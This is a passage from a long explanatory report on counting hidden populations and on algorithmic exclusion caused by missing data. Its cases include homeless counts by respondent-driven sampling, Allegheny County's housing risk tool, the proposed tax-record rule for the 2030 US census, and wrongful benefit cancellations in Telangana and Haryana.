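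That share could be too high if the recruitment chains stay mostly within the group where they began. KCRHA's *Point-in-Time Count 2026 Under Way* (2026) reports that outreach workers gave the first coupons to people living in encampments. The estimate relies on those people knowing and recruiting enough people who sleep in shelters.

Nobody has compared the method with a visual count on the same night. Instead, Almquist and colleagues used the county's counts from 2007 to 2020 to forecast what a visual count would have found in 2022. The forecast was 6,819 unsheltered people (95% interval 5,277 to 8,360), and the network estimate was 7,685 (6,816 to 8,555). They regard the overlap as strong evidence that the two methods agree, but the forecast is so uncertain that its interval would have overlapped with a wide range of estimates.

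The comparison for 2024, between a network estimate of 9,692 adults and a forecast of 8,946, is even weaker. The forecast was made by adding a trend to the 2022 network estimate, so it was not an independent check. If visual counts miss many people, a method that reaches hidden people should produce a clearly higher number, but these comparisons cannot show whether it does.

The network survey has practical advantages. It needed only about 111 volunteers in 2024, and it collects information about needs from the same people it uses for the count. Cheating seems to have been rare. The team found 11 entries that year from four people who had taken the survey more than once, including one who had apparently used his own coupons.

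Being interviewed does not put anyone on a housing list. To limit how much they knew about participants, the interviewers recorded only the first two letters of each name and the month and year of birth, and they kept contact details for payments separately. The eScience Institute's *A new approach to understanding homelessness in King County* (2026) reports that the survey's newer app allows its data to be integrated with the local homelessness database. An agency could also offer to register people at the interview site.

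### How much the estimates vary

People tend to recruit others like themselves, so 100 linked interviews contain less information than 100 independent ones. If the 100 people in the housing example were independent draws, the 95% interval around the total of 11,000 would run from about 8,400 to 14,900. With the coupon shares used earlier, a single long chain would triple the variance and widen the interval to about 7,000 to 19,000. The variance can be even larger when chains branch, because several recruits share the same recruiter.

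Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, simulated surveys on real social networks under conditions favorable to the method. The estimates were right on average but varied much more than researchers had assumed, so any one survey could be far off. They concluded that the method might not be suitable for important parts of public health surveillance.

The usual precaution was to interview twice as many people as a simple random sample would need. *An empirical examination of respondent driven sampling design effects* tested this rule on data from nine studies in six countries and found that doubling the sample may not be enough.

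King County's 2022 interval looks too narrow. It extends about 870 people either side of the estimate, but even a simple random sample of 671 people would have given a margin of about 1,200. The 2024 interval is more plausible because it is wider than a simple random sample would give.

### The test in Uganda

Researchers can rarely check the method's results, because it is meant for populations that nobody has listed. McCreesh and colleagues therefore tested it in 25 Ugandan villages where an existing health study had data on all 2,402 male household heads. Starting with ten seeds, they recruited 927 of these men in 54 days, offering soap, salt or school books worth about $1.

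The recruits were broadly representative. As the theory predicts, they had more contacts than the whole population, 12.1 on average compared with 9.2. But the sample under-represented younger men, richer men, and men whose HIV status or number of sexual partners was missing from the health study.

Weighting by contacts brought only 31% to 37% of the estimates closer to the truth, depending on the formula and sample size, and the typical error rose slightly, from 6 to 7 percentage points. The 95% intervals contained the true figure only 50% to 74% of the time.

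Weighting by number of contacts corrects only for differences in that number, and the men the survey missed did not have markedly fewer contacts than the others. Interviews suggested instead that older men did not give coupons to young unmarried men because they did not think of them as household heads, and that a bar of soap was less of an incentive for richer men.

The same problems could easily affect a survey of homeless people. A woman staying on a friend's sofa may not think of herself as homeless, and her friends may not think of her that way either. If they never offer her a coupon, the question about contacts will not help.

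The missing health data suggest a more serious problem for an agency trying to fill gaps in its records. McCreesh and colleagues think men who had refused to take part in the health study were also more likely to avoid the new survey. Acquaintances can reach someone the agency has overlooked, but may have less success with someone who wants nothing to do with researchers or officials.

This was one survey of an unusually open population, and it recruited 39% of the men, far more than the small share the theory assumes. McCreesh and colleagues still think it may be a best case, since stigma and fear could make recruitment more selective elsewhere. They recommend treating respondent-driven samples as convenience samples, though perhaps better ones than most.

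### Choosing recruits at random

One way to reduce the bias is to stop participants from choosing whom to recruit. In *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling*, Visokay, Boudreau and colleagues (2026) asked each participant for a list of contacts, then picked recruits from it at random. They tested the method by phone on garment workers in Bangladesh during the COVID-19 pandemic, when interviewers could not visit factories or homes. Participants received 10 taka, about $0.12, for each garment worker's number they supplied from their recent calls.

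In one arm of the experiment, the researchers called the contacts whom participants felt most comfortable referring, as in an ordinary respondent-driven survey. In the other, they drew names at random. They then compared six characteristics of the male recruits, such as age and schooling, with those of 1,500 workers surveyed in 2017.

The uncertainty was calculated in two ways. The standard method produced narrow intervals. The other, the tree bootstrap, redraws the sample many times by picking seeds at random, then some of their recruits, then some of those people's recruits. This preserves the links between recruiters and recruits and usually gives wider intervals.

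| Who chose the recruits | Type of interval | Standardised error | Intervals containing the 2017 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Standard | 3.7 | 0 of 6 |
| Participants | Tree bootstrap | 3.1 | 4 of 6 |
| Random draw | Standard | 3.2 | 1 of 6 |
| Random draw | Tree bootstrap | 2.5 | 5 of 6 |

Random choice reduced the error by 14% with the standard method and by 20% with the tree bootstrap. Most of the improvement in the intervals came from the bootstrap, which an ordinary survey can also use. The comparison is imperfect because the workforce may have changed since 2017.

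The experiment failed among women. Fewer women than men talked to other garment workers by phone, and the women who agreed to share numbers gave fewer. Some used a phone that a husband or male relative owned or monitored. One woman said she knew other workers but did not want to cause them problems. The women's recruitment chains died out, so Visokay and colleagues report results only for men.

They also warn against using this version with stigmatised groups, including homeless people, because it asks participants to give other people's details. It would suit people who are hard to reach for practical reasons, such as families displaced by a flood. For a homelessness agency, coupons remain safer, even though they let participants choose the recruits.

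### Correcting for uneven recruitment

Another approach accepts that people have preferences and adjusts the weights for them. Suppose participants are $\phi$ times as likely to give a coupon to a registered contact as to an unregistered one. The chance of recruiting a person is then proportional to

$$\phi^{u}\,(\phi\, d_1 + d_0),$$

where $u$ is 1 if the person is registered and 0 if not, $d_1$ is the number of their contacts who are registered, and $d_0$ is the number who are not.

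For example, let $\phi = 2$. A registered man with 6 registered and 4 unregistered contacts has a value of 2 × (12 + 4) = 32. An unregistered man with 2 registered and 8 unregistered contacts has a value of 4 + 8 = 12. Each has ten contacts, so the ordinary method would weight them equally. The corrected method gives the unregistered man's answers 32/12 ≈ 2.7 times as much weight as the registered man's.

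Beaudry and Gile developed this correction in 2020 for one preference at a time. *Inference from Multivariate Differential Recruitment in Respondent-Driven Sampling Data* (Reinoso, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) extends it to several preferences at once, such as those based on a contact's job, the difference in age and how often the two people talk. The new method did better than the earlier ones in simulations where people knew, and preferred to recruit, others like themselves. The researchers also applied it to a survey of Venezuelan adults in Santiago, Chile, but they could not check whether the corrected results were more accurate because that population's true characteristics were unknown.

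Acquaintance may also be one-sided. In Uganda, recruiters had named only 30% of their recruits as contacts when first interviewed. *Partially Directed Configuration Model with Homophily and Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Sepulveda-Peñaloza and Beaudry, 2025) allows for one-way ties and for people's tendency to know others like themselves. In simulations, this improved the estimates in a range of realistic conditions.

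These corrections make more use of the people a survey has reached, but they require more information. To adjust for a preference for registered contacts, interviewers must ask each participant how many of their contacts are registered, and many people may not know. They also cannot adjust for a preference that nobody thought to measure. In Uganda, the researchers would have had to realise that participants did not regard young unmarried men as household heads.

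### People whom the chains cannot reach

Someone with no contacts in the population cannot receive a coupon, and the formula would give them a weight of one divided by zero. Capture-recapture similarly cannot account for people who have no chance of appearing on any list. Almquist and colleagues expect to miss some isolated homeless people despite their efforts, and regard their estimate as closer to a lower bound.

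Respondent-driven sampling can also miss whole groups. Volz and Heckathorn acknowledge that its results apply only to the largest connected part of the network. They consider this a minor limitation because that part includes 99% of people in a purely random network with an average of five links per person. But people don't form acquaintances at random. In Uganda, McCreesh and colleagues could confirm only that at least 73% of the men belonged to a single network, even though they were neighbours in an area of about 38 square kilometres.

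If two groups do not mix, for instance because they speak different languages, researchers can start chains in each. They could then describe each group but not estimate the groups' relative sizes, so an agency would need a separate outside count of each group to combine the results soundly.

People also recruit through their connections only while they feel safe doing so. *HIV Infection among Men Who Have Sex with Men in Kampala, Uganda* reports a survey in which recruitment slumped twice after arrests in 2008, and participants redeemed only 455 of the 1,706 coupons.

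## The case for a separate route when data are missing

Linking, estimation and recruitment, even used together, will leave some people without a usable record. Supporters of a separate route therefore argue that an allocator should include a check for records too thin to support a prediction, and that the agency should decide those cases by other means, such as an interview.

### A harm distinct from bias

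The economist Catherine Tucker has argued that missing data deserve their own place in the law on automated decisions. Tucker (2023), in *Algorithmic exclusion*, starts from the standard prediction equation

$$Y = X\beta + \epsilon,$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $X$ is the data about one person, $\beta$ is the set of weights that a model has learned from other people, and $\epsilon$ is the error. Most work on bias concerns $\beta$. A hiring model might, for example, give too much weight to a four-year degree. Algorithmic exclusion concerns $X$: if a person's own data are missing, the model cannot make a proper prediction about them, however good its weights are. Albert and Delano (2022), in *Algorithmic Exclusion*, had already used the term, with direct and indirect subtypes.

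Missing predictions are common even in industries built on personal data. Tucker describes a study in which researchers asked 14 data brokers, companies that compile and sell consumer profiles, to predict the age and gender of 35,000 people from their web browsers. One broker returned 14,342 predictions, but twelve of the others returned fewer than 2,400 each.

An audit that covers only scored applicants will not detect how missing data affect approvals. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and has enough data to score 950 people in one group and 700 in the other. It approves 60% of the people it scores in each group, and no one else. The audit would show equal approval rates, although 57% of all applicants in the first group and 42% in the second got loans.

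Tucker (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, proposes adding the word "exclusion" to American bills on automated decisions where they refer to "bias, discrimination, and other harms". She would also require audits to identify people who lack the data a system needs. For the European Union's AI Act, she suggests language on unjustified exclusion due to missing data and missing output.

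### People without credit scores

Tucker's main example is credit reporting. American credit files usually include mortgage payments but not rent, so years of paying rent on time may do nothing for a tenant's score. White households occupy 64% of owner-occupied homes and 41% of rented ones, while Black households occupy 8% and 19%. A bill the House of Representatives passed in 2020 aimed to correct false entries in credit files but did not address missing ones.

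Tucker suggests that a credit agency explaining a decision should tell the applicant which data it lacked. That would cost little, but adding rent payments to the applicant's file would cost more. One company charges tenants $5 a month to report them, and forcing landlords to report them could push up rents. She acknowledges that the benefit to accuracy and the effect on racial gaps are unknown.

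Fewer people are affected than a well-known estimate suggests. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, reported that 26 million adults had no credit record in 2010. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) cuts this to 13.5 million, because the original sample left out files that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts.

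| Share of US adults | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| A record but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| A score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The correction mostly moved people from the group with no credit record to the group whose record was too thin or too old to score. In 2020, the first group had about 7 million adults and the second had 25 million. The 7 million figure is uncertain because the CFPB calculates it by subtracting the number of credit files from the Census Bureau's estimate of the adult population. If that estimate were 1% too low, the true number would be about 9.6 million.

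### Objections to Tucker's proposal

Tucker argues that a system can't always fill in missing values, because imputation needs some information about the person and many excluded people have no row in the data at all. Her research on commercial systems also suggests that they usually return no prediction instead of attempting a sophisticated correction.

She expects compliance to be cheap because firms would only have to document failures that already happen, and because software can detect a missing input automatically. In administrative records, detection is harder than she suggests, because a database may store an unrecorded hospital visit as an ordinary zero.

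A rule against missing predictions could also encourage firms to produce bad ones. Tucker answers that auditors can at least examine a bad prediction and trace its cause. This helps the auditor more than the applicant, who may get an interview with no score but be refused because of a wrongly low one.

Tucker would exempt people who choose to stay out of the data. She deliberately makes no recommendation about what an agency should do once it finds that it is excluding someone, so her proposal would expose the problem without providing a separate route.

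### The Allegheny housing tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh and runs the Hello Baby programme, has had a separate route in its housing system since August 2020. The county needs some way to ration places: in 2019 it assessed more than 2,000 eligible households, but only about 800 longer-term housing units became free. Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020) sets out the original design of the Allegheny Housing Assessment:

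1. Three models use county records on health care, jail, courts, child welfare and past housing services. They predict whether a person will have a Medicaid-funded psychiatric hospital stay, a jail booking, or four or more emergency room visits in the next 12 months.
2. Each model gives a score from 1 to 20, which converts to between 0 and 5 points. The tool adds the points and sorts people into ten equal groups, so the final score runs from 1 to 10.
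3. A data quality flag shows whether the person has had an identification number in the county's database for at least 90 days.
4. If not, staff ask the person a set of questions, the alternative assessment, which also produces a score from 1 to 10.
5. The higher of the two scores sets the person's priority.

The flag is crude because it measures the age of the identification number, so a person who visited one clinic four months ago and never came back would pass. Staff must therefore also use the alternative for people who recently moved to the county, have not lived there consistently, or are fleeing domestic violence. The tool produces a main score even for people who fail the check, so an audit that counted only missing outputs would find nothing wrong.

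The developers built the alternative from the VI-SPDAT, the county's previous assessment. That interview could take 45 minutes and included questions about drug use and exchanging sex for money. The developers removed 39 questions that staff disliked or found repetitive, then used 5,059 past interviews to find which of the remaining answers best predicted the three outcomes. Adults without children now answer 27 questions.

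They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who goes on to have the outcome scores higher than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 50%. The VI-SPDAT scored 57% to 59% and the alternative 70% to 78%, although the alternative's range includes results from interviews that its developers had used to build it. Both tools use the same answers, so much of the VI-SPDAT's weakness probably lay in how it weighted them.

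Deaths provide a check that depends less on who uses services. People who scored 10 on the alternative were 2.6 times as likely to die within a year as people with lower scores, compared with 3.6 times for the main tool.

The alternative replaces a person's missing history, but it was still trained on events in county records, so it shares the weakness of using contact with services to measure need. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) reports that, for the 2025 update, the county trained the two health models only on people enrolled in Medicaid (13,673 of 18,008 assessments) because it could not observe the health outcomes of anyone else.

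That update also added a fourth outcome, any stay in a shelter or contact with street outreach, and gave it half the weight in the main score. The alternative predicts this outcome barely better than chance, with an AUC of 55.3% (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, 2026). A 10 on the alternative may no longer mean the same as a 10 on the main score, though the county still calls the two scores comparable.

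### Who used the alternative

*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,542 assessments of single Black and white adults between January 2018 and March 2022, about a third of them after the tool's launch. The outcome was enrolment with a housing provider, which does not always lead to a home. One of the researchers had led the tool's development, and the county commented on a draft but had no power to block publication.

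| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average data quality flag (1 is a pass) | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Took the alternative assessment | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Alternative score set their priority | 8.0% | 20.7% |
| Enrolled, before the tool | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Enrolled, after the tool | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Enrolled after the alternative assessment | 15.4% | 30.0% |

The developers had expected fewer than 10% of households to need the alternative, and the county's current estimate is about 5%. In this study, 18% of single adults took it after the launch. White clients were about twice as likely as Black clients to take it, mainly because their data were poorer. According to staff notes, the White clients had more often lived outside the county for part of the time and had used its services less.

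Black and white clients enrolled at similar rates when the main score set their priority. The figures in the table imply that, after the launch, roughly 20% of Black clients and 21% of white clients enrolled through the main route. The racial gap appeared among people who came through the alternative route.

This may help explain why the tool did not have the effect its developers predicted. Their simulation used the main score for everyone, and it gave Black single adults 76 more of 415 places than the VI-SPDAT would have. On its web page *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says the model improved equity. Cheng and colleagues found that the model's scores were more even between the races than the old ones, but found no evidence that the gap in enrolment had narrowed.

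They then tested whether other differences could account for the gap among the 399 people who took the alternative. Their logistic regression estimates how each factor changes the odds of enrolling:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Black} + \beta_2\,\text{score} + \beta_3\,\text{alternative used} + \beta_4\,\text{data quality} + \dots$$

Here $p$ is the probability of enrolment and $e^{\beta_1}$ is the ratio of a Black client's odds to a white client's. A ratio of 1 would mean no gap.

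| Factors taken into account | Odds ratio | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Race only | 0.45 | Yes |
| Priority score | 0.54 | Yes |
| Also data quality and which score was used | 0.50 | Yes |
| Also age, gender and eligibility, such as veteran status | 0.57 | No |
| Also year and season | 0.52 | No |

The ratio changes little from row to row, but the uncertainty grows down the table. The 95% interval for the last row runs from about 0.25 to 1.09, so the data are consistent with a large racial gap or none. Only about 135 of the 399 clients were Black. White clients were also more likely to be chronically homeless or disabled, which can affect eligibility, and the launch coincided with the pandemic. Cheng and colleagues call the evidence of a racial gap on this route borderline.

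People with poor data remained at a disadvantage even with the separate route. At the same priority score, and after controlling for the other factors in the analysis, people who passed the data check had about twice the odds of enrolling as people who failed it. Some of those who failed may have been harder to find when a place came up, because the county removes people from the waiting list if it cannot reach them for 45 days, unless they are in a shelter or an outreach programme.

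### The least recorded are not always the worst off

Giving extra priority to people with missing records, on the assumption that they are disadvantaged, would have favoured white clients in Allegheny County, because Black clients had fuller records. Those records come from jails, courts and child welfare investigations as well as clinics, so a full file can itself be a sign of hardship.

The rule of using the higher score may already give a small bonus of this kind. Cheng and colleagues found no correlation between the two scores among people who had both. If two unrelated scores are each equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, the chance of at least one 10 is 19%, compared with 10% for a single score. A second assessment therefore improves a person's chance of a high score even if it contains no information about need. The rule is still defensible because a low main score may reflect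 only an empty file. But an agency could avoid the bonus by using the alternative score alone for people who fail the check.

White clients who took the alternative scored higher on it than Black clients did, 6.1 on average against 5.1, so these findings do not show that the white clients needed housing less. The study covers only people who asked for help, so it cannot show whether people who never contact the county are worse off.

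### Other ways to decide

An agency can have its model abstain and refer the case to a person instead of using a second score. One version bases referral on the model's uncertainty. If the cut-off for help is a predicted risk of 30%, the agency might rely on a prediction only when it is at least two standard errors from the cut-off. It would then turn down someone with a predicted risk of 20% and a standard error of 3 points, but refer someone with the same risk and a standard error of 10 points. Unlike a 90-day rule, this test depends on what is in the file, but it fails when false zeros make the standard error too small.

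The main drawback of referral is that it takes skilled staff time, and two caseworkers may judge the same person differently. Allegheny County uses referral as a backup to its scoring tool. Clients can't opt out if the county has enough data on them, but staff can refer a case to a conference when the score doesn't fit what the person has told them.

Agencies can also rely on self-declared need, which requires no past records. But people then have to disclose painful things to a stranger, and anyone unwilling to do so may lose their place to someone more forthcoming. The Centre for Social Data Analytics found that many people with a jail record in the county's files had denied it in the VI-SPDAT interview. When someone has no file, the county has no records to check their answers against, whether they are hiding a problem or exaggerating one.

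Universal provision removes the need to rank anyone, but its main drawback is expense. Allegheny County would have needed about 1,200 more housing units in 2019 to serve every household it assessed. A county can still offer cheaper services to everyone. In Allegheny, single adults can go straight to an emergency shelter without the assessment that controls access to longer-term housing.

### People who never ask

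All these routes begin when someone makes contact. Nobody will run the data check on a man who sleeps under a bridge and has never called the county's housing office, so it won't flag his missing records. Universal provision would not help him either unless he knew about it and was willing to come.

Allegheny County has a street team for people with severe psychiatric symptoms who are unwilling or unable to use ordinary services. The county's Department of Human Services acknowledges that no single referral process can find everyone eligible, so the team takes referrals both from service providers and from data. Neither route can find someone who has not met a provider and is not in the data.

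The Allegheny County Department of Human Services estimated that 1,108 people were homeless in the county on one night in February 2026, 178 of them outside the shelters (*Department of Human Services Releases 2026 Community Counts Results*, 2026). The estimate used random sampling for the first time. If interviewers also asked people whether they had ever contacted the housing office, the county could estimate how many people its separate route had never had a chance to help.

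## Whether more records add people or remove them

The same set of linked files can add people to a list or remove them, depending on what the agency does when the files don't match. In Allegheny County, staff ask a person more questions when a record is missing. Other agencies treat a missing record as a reason to doubt that the person belongs on the list. People who favour linking files usually have in mind someone whom one agency has overlooked and another has on file, while critics think of someone who lost her place on a list because a second file disagreed with the first.

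### The any-file rule and the required-file rule

Under an *any-file rule*, an agency counts everyone who appears in at least one of its files. Under a *required-file rule*, it counts only people it can confirm in one particular file.

Suppose a town has 1,000 residents and three files, from the tax office, the benefits office and a clinic. Each file also lists a few people who have moved away.

| Who counts | Residents counted | Residents missed | Former residents counted | Total |
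|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the tax file | 880 | 120 | 20 | 900 |
| Anyone in the tax or benefits file | 950 | 50 | 30 | 980 |
| Anyone in any of the three files | 980 | 20 | 40 | 1,020 |
| Only people in the tax file and at least one other | 600 | 400 | 5 | 605 |

Under the any-file rule, each new file adds residents whom the others missed, along with some people who have left. If the town requires a tax record, adding the benefits and clinic files leaves the total at 900. If it also requires a second confirmation, the total falls to 605. The advantage of the stricter rules is that they include fewer former residents.

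The gap between the two approaches widens as files accumulate. If each of $k$ files covers a share $p$ of the residents, independently of the others, the shares that an agency counts are

$$\text{in any file: } 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{in every file: } p^k.$$

If three files each cover 90% of residents and their omissions are independent, a rule that accepts a record in any file includes 99.9% of residents, and a rule that requires a record in all three includes 72.9%. The gap is usually smaller with real files, because the same people tend to be missing from several of them.

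Agencies also use files to disqualify people. A match with the vehicle register may suggest that a family is too well off for subsidised food, and a match with a death record stops a pension. A false match can disqualify an eligible person whose own records are good. If each of 20 files has a 0.5% chance of wrongly disqualifying an eligible person, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one will do so is $1 - 0.995^{20}$, or about 9.5%.

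The Census Bureau's experimental 2020 count mostly followed the any-file rule, and adding files added people. Brown and Murray-Close report that driver's licence data raised the estimates by 3.0% in the five states that supplied it, and that state welfare data raised them by 2.0% in the states that supplied it.

### The proposed rule for the 2030 census

The US Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, now proposes a rule for the official count that is closer to a required-file rule. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 10 September, at 91 FR 57524. In 2020 the Bureau counted people where they lived and slept most of the time. It included foreign citizens living in the country, whatever their legal status, but not foreign visitors.

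Under a draft regulation for the 2030 census, a person's usual residence would be the place where they "lawfully spent the greatest number of days" between 3 January and 1 April. *The proposal* (2026), from Hands Off Our Census, a campaign against the rule, quotes the draft's next sentence: the residence "should be consistent with, and evidenced by, their tax records". The draft's examples of these records are tax returns and W-2s, the wage statements that employers issue.

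The proposal would also limit which noncitizens count when the government divides House of Representatives seats among the states. It would still count lawful permanent residents, who hold green cards, but not international students, people on work visas, or refugees and asylees without green cards, however long they had lived in the country. The record count by Brown and colleagues included about 22 million noncitizens without permanent residence in 2020, though some may have left by census day.

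The rule would also bar questions about race and ethnicity from the census form, making it harder to tell whether the other changes had worsened the undercount of particular groups.

The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2026. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports that the public filed nearly 150,000 comments before the extended deadline of 2 November, and that most opposed the rule. Among House members who commented, 153 Democrats opposed it and 45 Republicans supported it. Talking Points Memo's *Commerce Overruled Treasury Concerns in Push to Narrow Census Count* (2026) reports that there had also been resistance inside the government. New York's attorney general has said she is exploring a legal challenge.

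### The government's reasons

The Census Bureau says its aims are to be faithful to the Constitution, protect the core census data better, and be efficient. Its legal argument starts from the claim that the census's only constitutional purpose is to apportion House seats by the number of qualifying persons in each state. The first census law, in 1790, counted people at their usual residence, and the Bureau has adjusted the detailed criteria many times since.

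The notice relies on *Franklin v. Massachusetts*, a 1992 case about federal staff serving overseas. The Supreme Court let the Bureau count them in their home states, and held that usual residence could include "some element of allegiance or enduring tie to a place". Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* describes the proposal as applying this idea to undocumented immigrants and others, who in the government's view lack such allegiance and so are not "true inhabitants".

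The proposal would use the Bureau's discretion over residence rules to leave out people who are present. *Franklin* supports wide discretion over those rules, but in that case the Bureau had used it to add people who were absent. The civil rights organisation MALDEF (2026) argues in its comment that the proposal breaches the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires a count of the whole number of persons in each state. States with large immigrant populations would have the most to lose. Axios cites a 2020 Pew Research Center estimate that California, Florida and Texas would each lose a seat if unauthorised immigrants were not counted.

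The tax clause has little to do with allegiance, since it would apply to citizens as well. There is still a practical reason to check census forms against records. When Brown and colleagues linked the 2020 census to their files, they found about 5.8 million duplicate entries and another 2.7 million for people who seemed ineligible, for instance because they had died. An any-file count that never removed anyone would keep many of these errors. But the Bureau can detect a duplicate when the same person's key appears twice, and a death from a death record, without requiring every living resident to have a tax record.

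### The estimate of 38 million people

The most widely quoted figure for the effect of the tax clause comes from the Coalition on Human Needs' *Proposed Census Rule Could Leave 38 Million Low-Income People Uncounted* (2026), which estimates that the rule could exclude more than 38 million people. The coalition is an advocacy group that wants the government to withdraw the rule. Its members include United Way and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.

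Talking Points Memo's *38 Million Low-Income People Could Be Excluded From Census* (2026) traces the 38 million figure to the 2023 Census Bureau paper by Brown and Murray-Close. According to the coalition, 88.5% of people in that study had some record from the Internal Revenue Service, which leaves 11.5% without one. That share of the 331.4 million people in the 2020 census is 38.1 million.

The companion paper by Brown and colleagues gives a slightly lower coverage rate, 88.0% of 341.6 million people, which leaves more people without tax records, about 41 million. It also shows which files each person appeared in, so readers can work out how the researchers knew about those 41 million.

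| Where people without a tax record appeared | Millions |
|---|---|
| Only in one third-party data file | 16.5 |
| Only as children, through a parent's record or birth information | 5.1 |
| Only in border arrival and departure records | 3.3 |
| Only in Medicaid records | 3.2 |
| Only in food and cash assistance records | 2.9 |
| In other files, or in more than one | 10.0 |
| Total | 41.0 |

The first row is the weakest part of the estimate. Its 16.5 million entries come from an outside supplier's file, which may hold old addresses or people who have moved abroad, and no government record backs them up. Without them, the total would fall from 41 million to about 24.5 million. The children in the estimate do exist, but the Bureau might accept a parent's tax record as evidence for a child. On the other hand, the 41 million excludes anyone who appears in no file, and such people presumably have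 no tax records either.

The coalition's headline also goes too far in calling all of these people low-income. The Bureau's data group people by the files they appear in, not by income. About six million appeared only in records of Medicaid or of food and cash assistance, so most of them are probably poor. Many of the others may be too, since people with incomes below a threshold do not have to file a tax return. But Brown and Murray-Close note that babies appear on tax forms only after a delay, whatever their parents earn.

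Roughly 32 million of the 41 million people without tax records were citizens. About 8.5 million were noncitizens, many of whom the rule would exclude anyway.

How many people the census would actually drop depends on how the Bureau applies the draft regulation, which uses the word "should" and whose sentence about tax records sets no penalty for lacking one. If the Bureau treated the clause as guidance for difficult cases, it might exclude few people. If it rejected every form without a matching tax record, the number could far exceed 38 million, because many people have tax records whose addresses would not match their census forms.

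The choice of tax record also matters. Only 75.9% of people in the record count appeared on a Form 1040, the main income tax return, so requiring one would put the inclusion of about 82 million people in doubt. The other tax files in the study hold versions of Form 1099, which reports payments such as freelance income and pensions. The study lists no separate file of W-2s. If it left them out, some wage earners who filed no return have a tax record that the 38 million figure doesn't account for.

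### Tax records with the wrong address

The coalition cites a Census Bureau simulation in which more than 30 million people had no address that appeared in both their tax records and the 2020 census, and another 34% had conflicting address information. Brown and Murray-Close found that 45.8% of people in the record count had more than one address. Many people move or study away from home, so multiple addresses are not necessarily errors.

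In a joint letter opposing the rule, The Census Project's *Proposed & Untested Changes to 2030 Census Residence Rule Risk the Accuracy* (2026), six former directors and acting directors of the Bureau explain some of the mismatches. The address on a tax record may be a post-office box, a business or the office of the accountant who prepared the return. In the 2020 experiment, 3.7 million tax returns covering 5.2 million people arrived too late for the state totals that the Bureau must deliver by 31 December. The Bureau's linkage system also failed to link nearly 6 million IRS records (about 2.7%) to its files.

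The proposed rule can give two addresses for the same person. A retired woman who lives in Michigan but spends January to March in Florida has spent most of the relevant days in Florida, but her tax return lists her Michigan address. Kermis and Shawber (2026), in *Why the 2030 Census May Not Live Up to the Previous Decennial*, also ask how a family should add up three months of days across several addresses, and what happens to someone who files no taxes.

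The former directors do not want the Bureau to give up tax records, which helped it improve its address list and avoid unnecessary visits in 2020. They recommend that when records conflict, the Bureau review the case further rather than reject the census form.

In the invented town, that would mean starting with the 1,020 people who appear in any file and visiting the 120 who are not in the tax file. Interviewers would confirm 100 of them as residents and remove the 20 who had left. The final list would contain 980 of the 1,000 residents, 100 more than under the tax rule, along with the 20 former residents whom the tax rule also includes. This would take 120 visits, and a national census would need millions.

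### Using linked files to establish legal status

According to MALDEF, the proposal invites comments on a possible census question about legal status and would also use tax and other administrative records to verify or fill in data. The kinds of records that revealed millions of uncounted noncitizens could therefore help exclude them.

Tax files were by far the best source for finding noncitizens whose legal status was unknown. Brown and colleagues found 60.8% of them only in tax files. If people come to believe that a tax return could be used against them, some may stop filing, and the any-file count would lose its main evidence that they exist.

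The files are also much better at showing that someone lives in the country than at showing whether they do so lawfully. Of the 11.7 million noncitizens with unknown status, 6.7 million were in that category because they had no linked immigration record and had a taxpayer number instead of a Social Security number. Brown and colleagues warn that some may be in the country legally, for example as dependants of someone with a work visa. Others may have gained legal status after an earlier record showed them without it, or may have visa records that the linkage missed.

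These errors do little harm to a population total, because the person counts as one resident whatever status is recorded. Under the proposed rule, however, a green card holder whose immigration record failed to link could disappear from the count.

### Ration cards in Telangana

Two Indian states have used linked records to remove people from benefit lists. Telangana's Samagra Vedika system combines records from many government departments into a profile of each household. The departments' files did not all share an identity number, so the software matches records on names, addresses and other details. The state used the profiles to look for families whose car or other signs of wealth would make them ineligible for subsidised food.

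Al Jazeera's *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024) reports that the state cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected about 142,000 new applications, without giving notice. Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, was one of the people affected. The system had confused her husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Officials defended the cancellations as a way to remove ineligible claimants and save public money.

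In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to do field checks on the cancelled cards. Al Jazeera reports that 491,899 people applied for a check. By July the state had processed 205,734 applications and found 15,471 of those applicants (7.5%) eligible.

That figure is useful, but it covers only people who knew about the checks and applied, so it is not the error rate for all 1.86 million cancellations. Families who had really become ineligible had less reason to apply, which would make the rate among applicants too high. Families who had moved away or given up may also not have applied, and some of them would have been eligible. The software can't be blamed for all the wrongful cancellations either, because officials were supposed to confirm its findings before acting on them.

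### Pensions in Haryana

Haryana's family database, the Parivar Pehchan Patra, gives each family an identity number and combines its members' ages, incomes and other details. The state uses it to decide who qualifies for benefits, including old-age pensions. Al Jazeera's *In India, an algorithm declares them dead; they have to prove they're alive* (2024) describes pensioners who lost their payments because the database listed them as dead. The best known, 102-year-old Dhuli Chand, protested by riding through his town in a mock wedding procession to show that he was alive.

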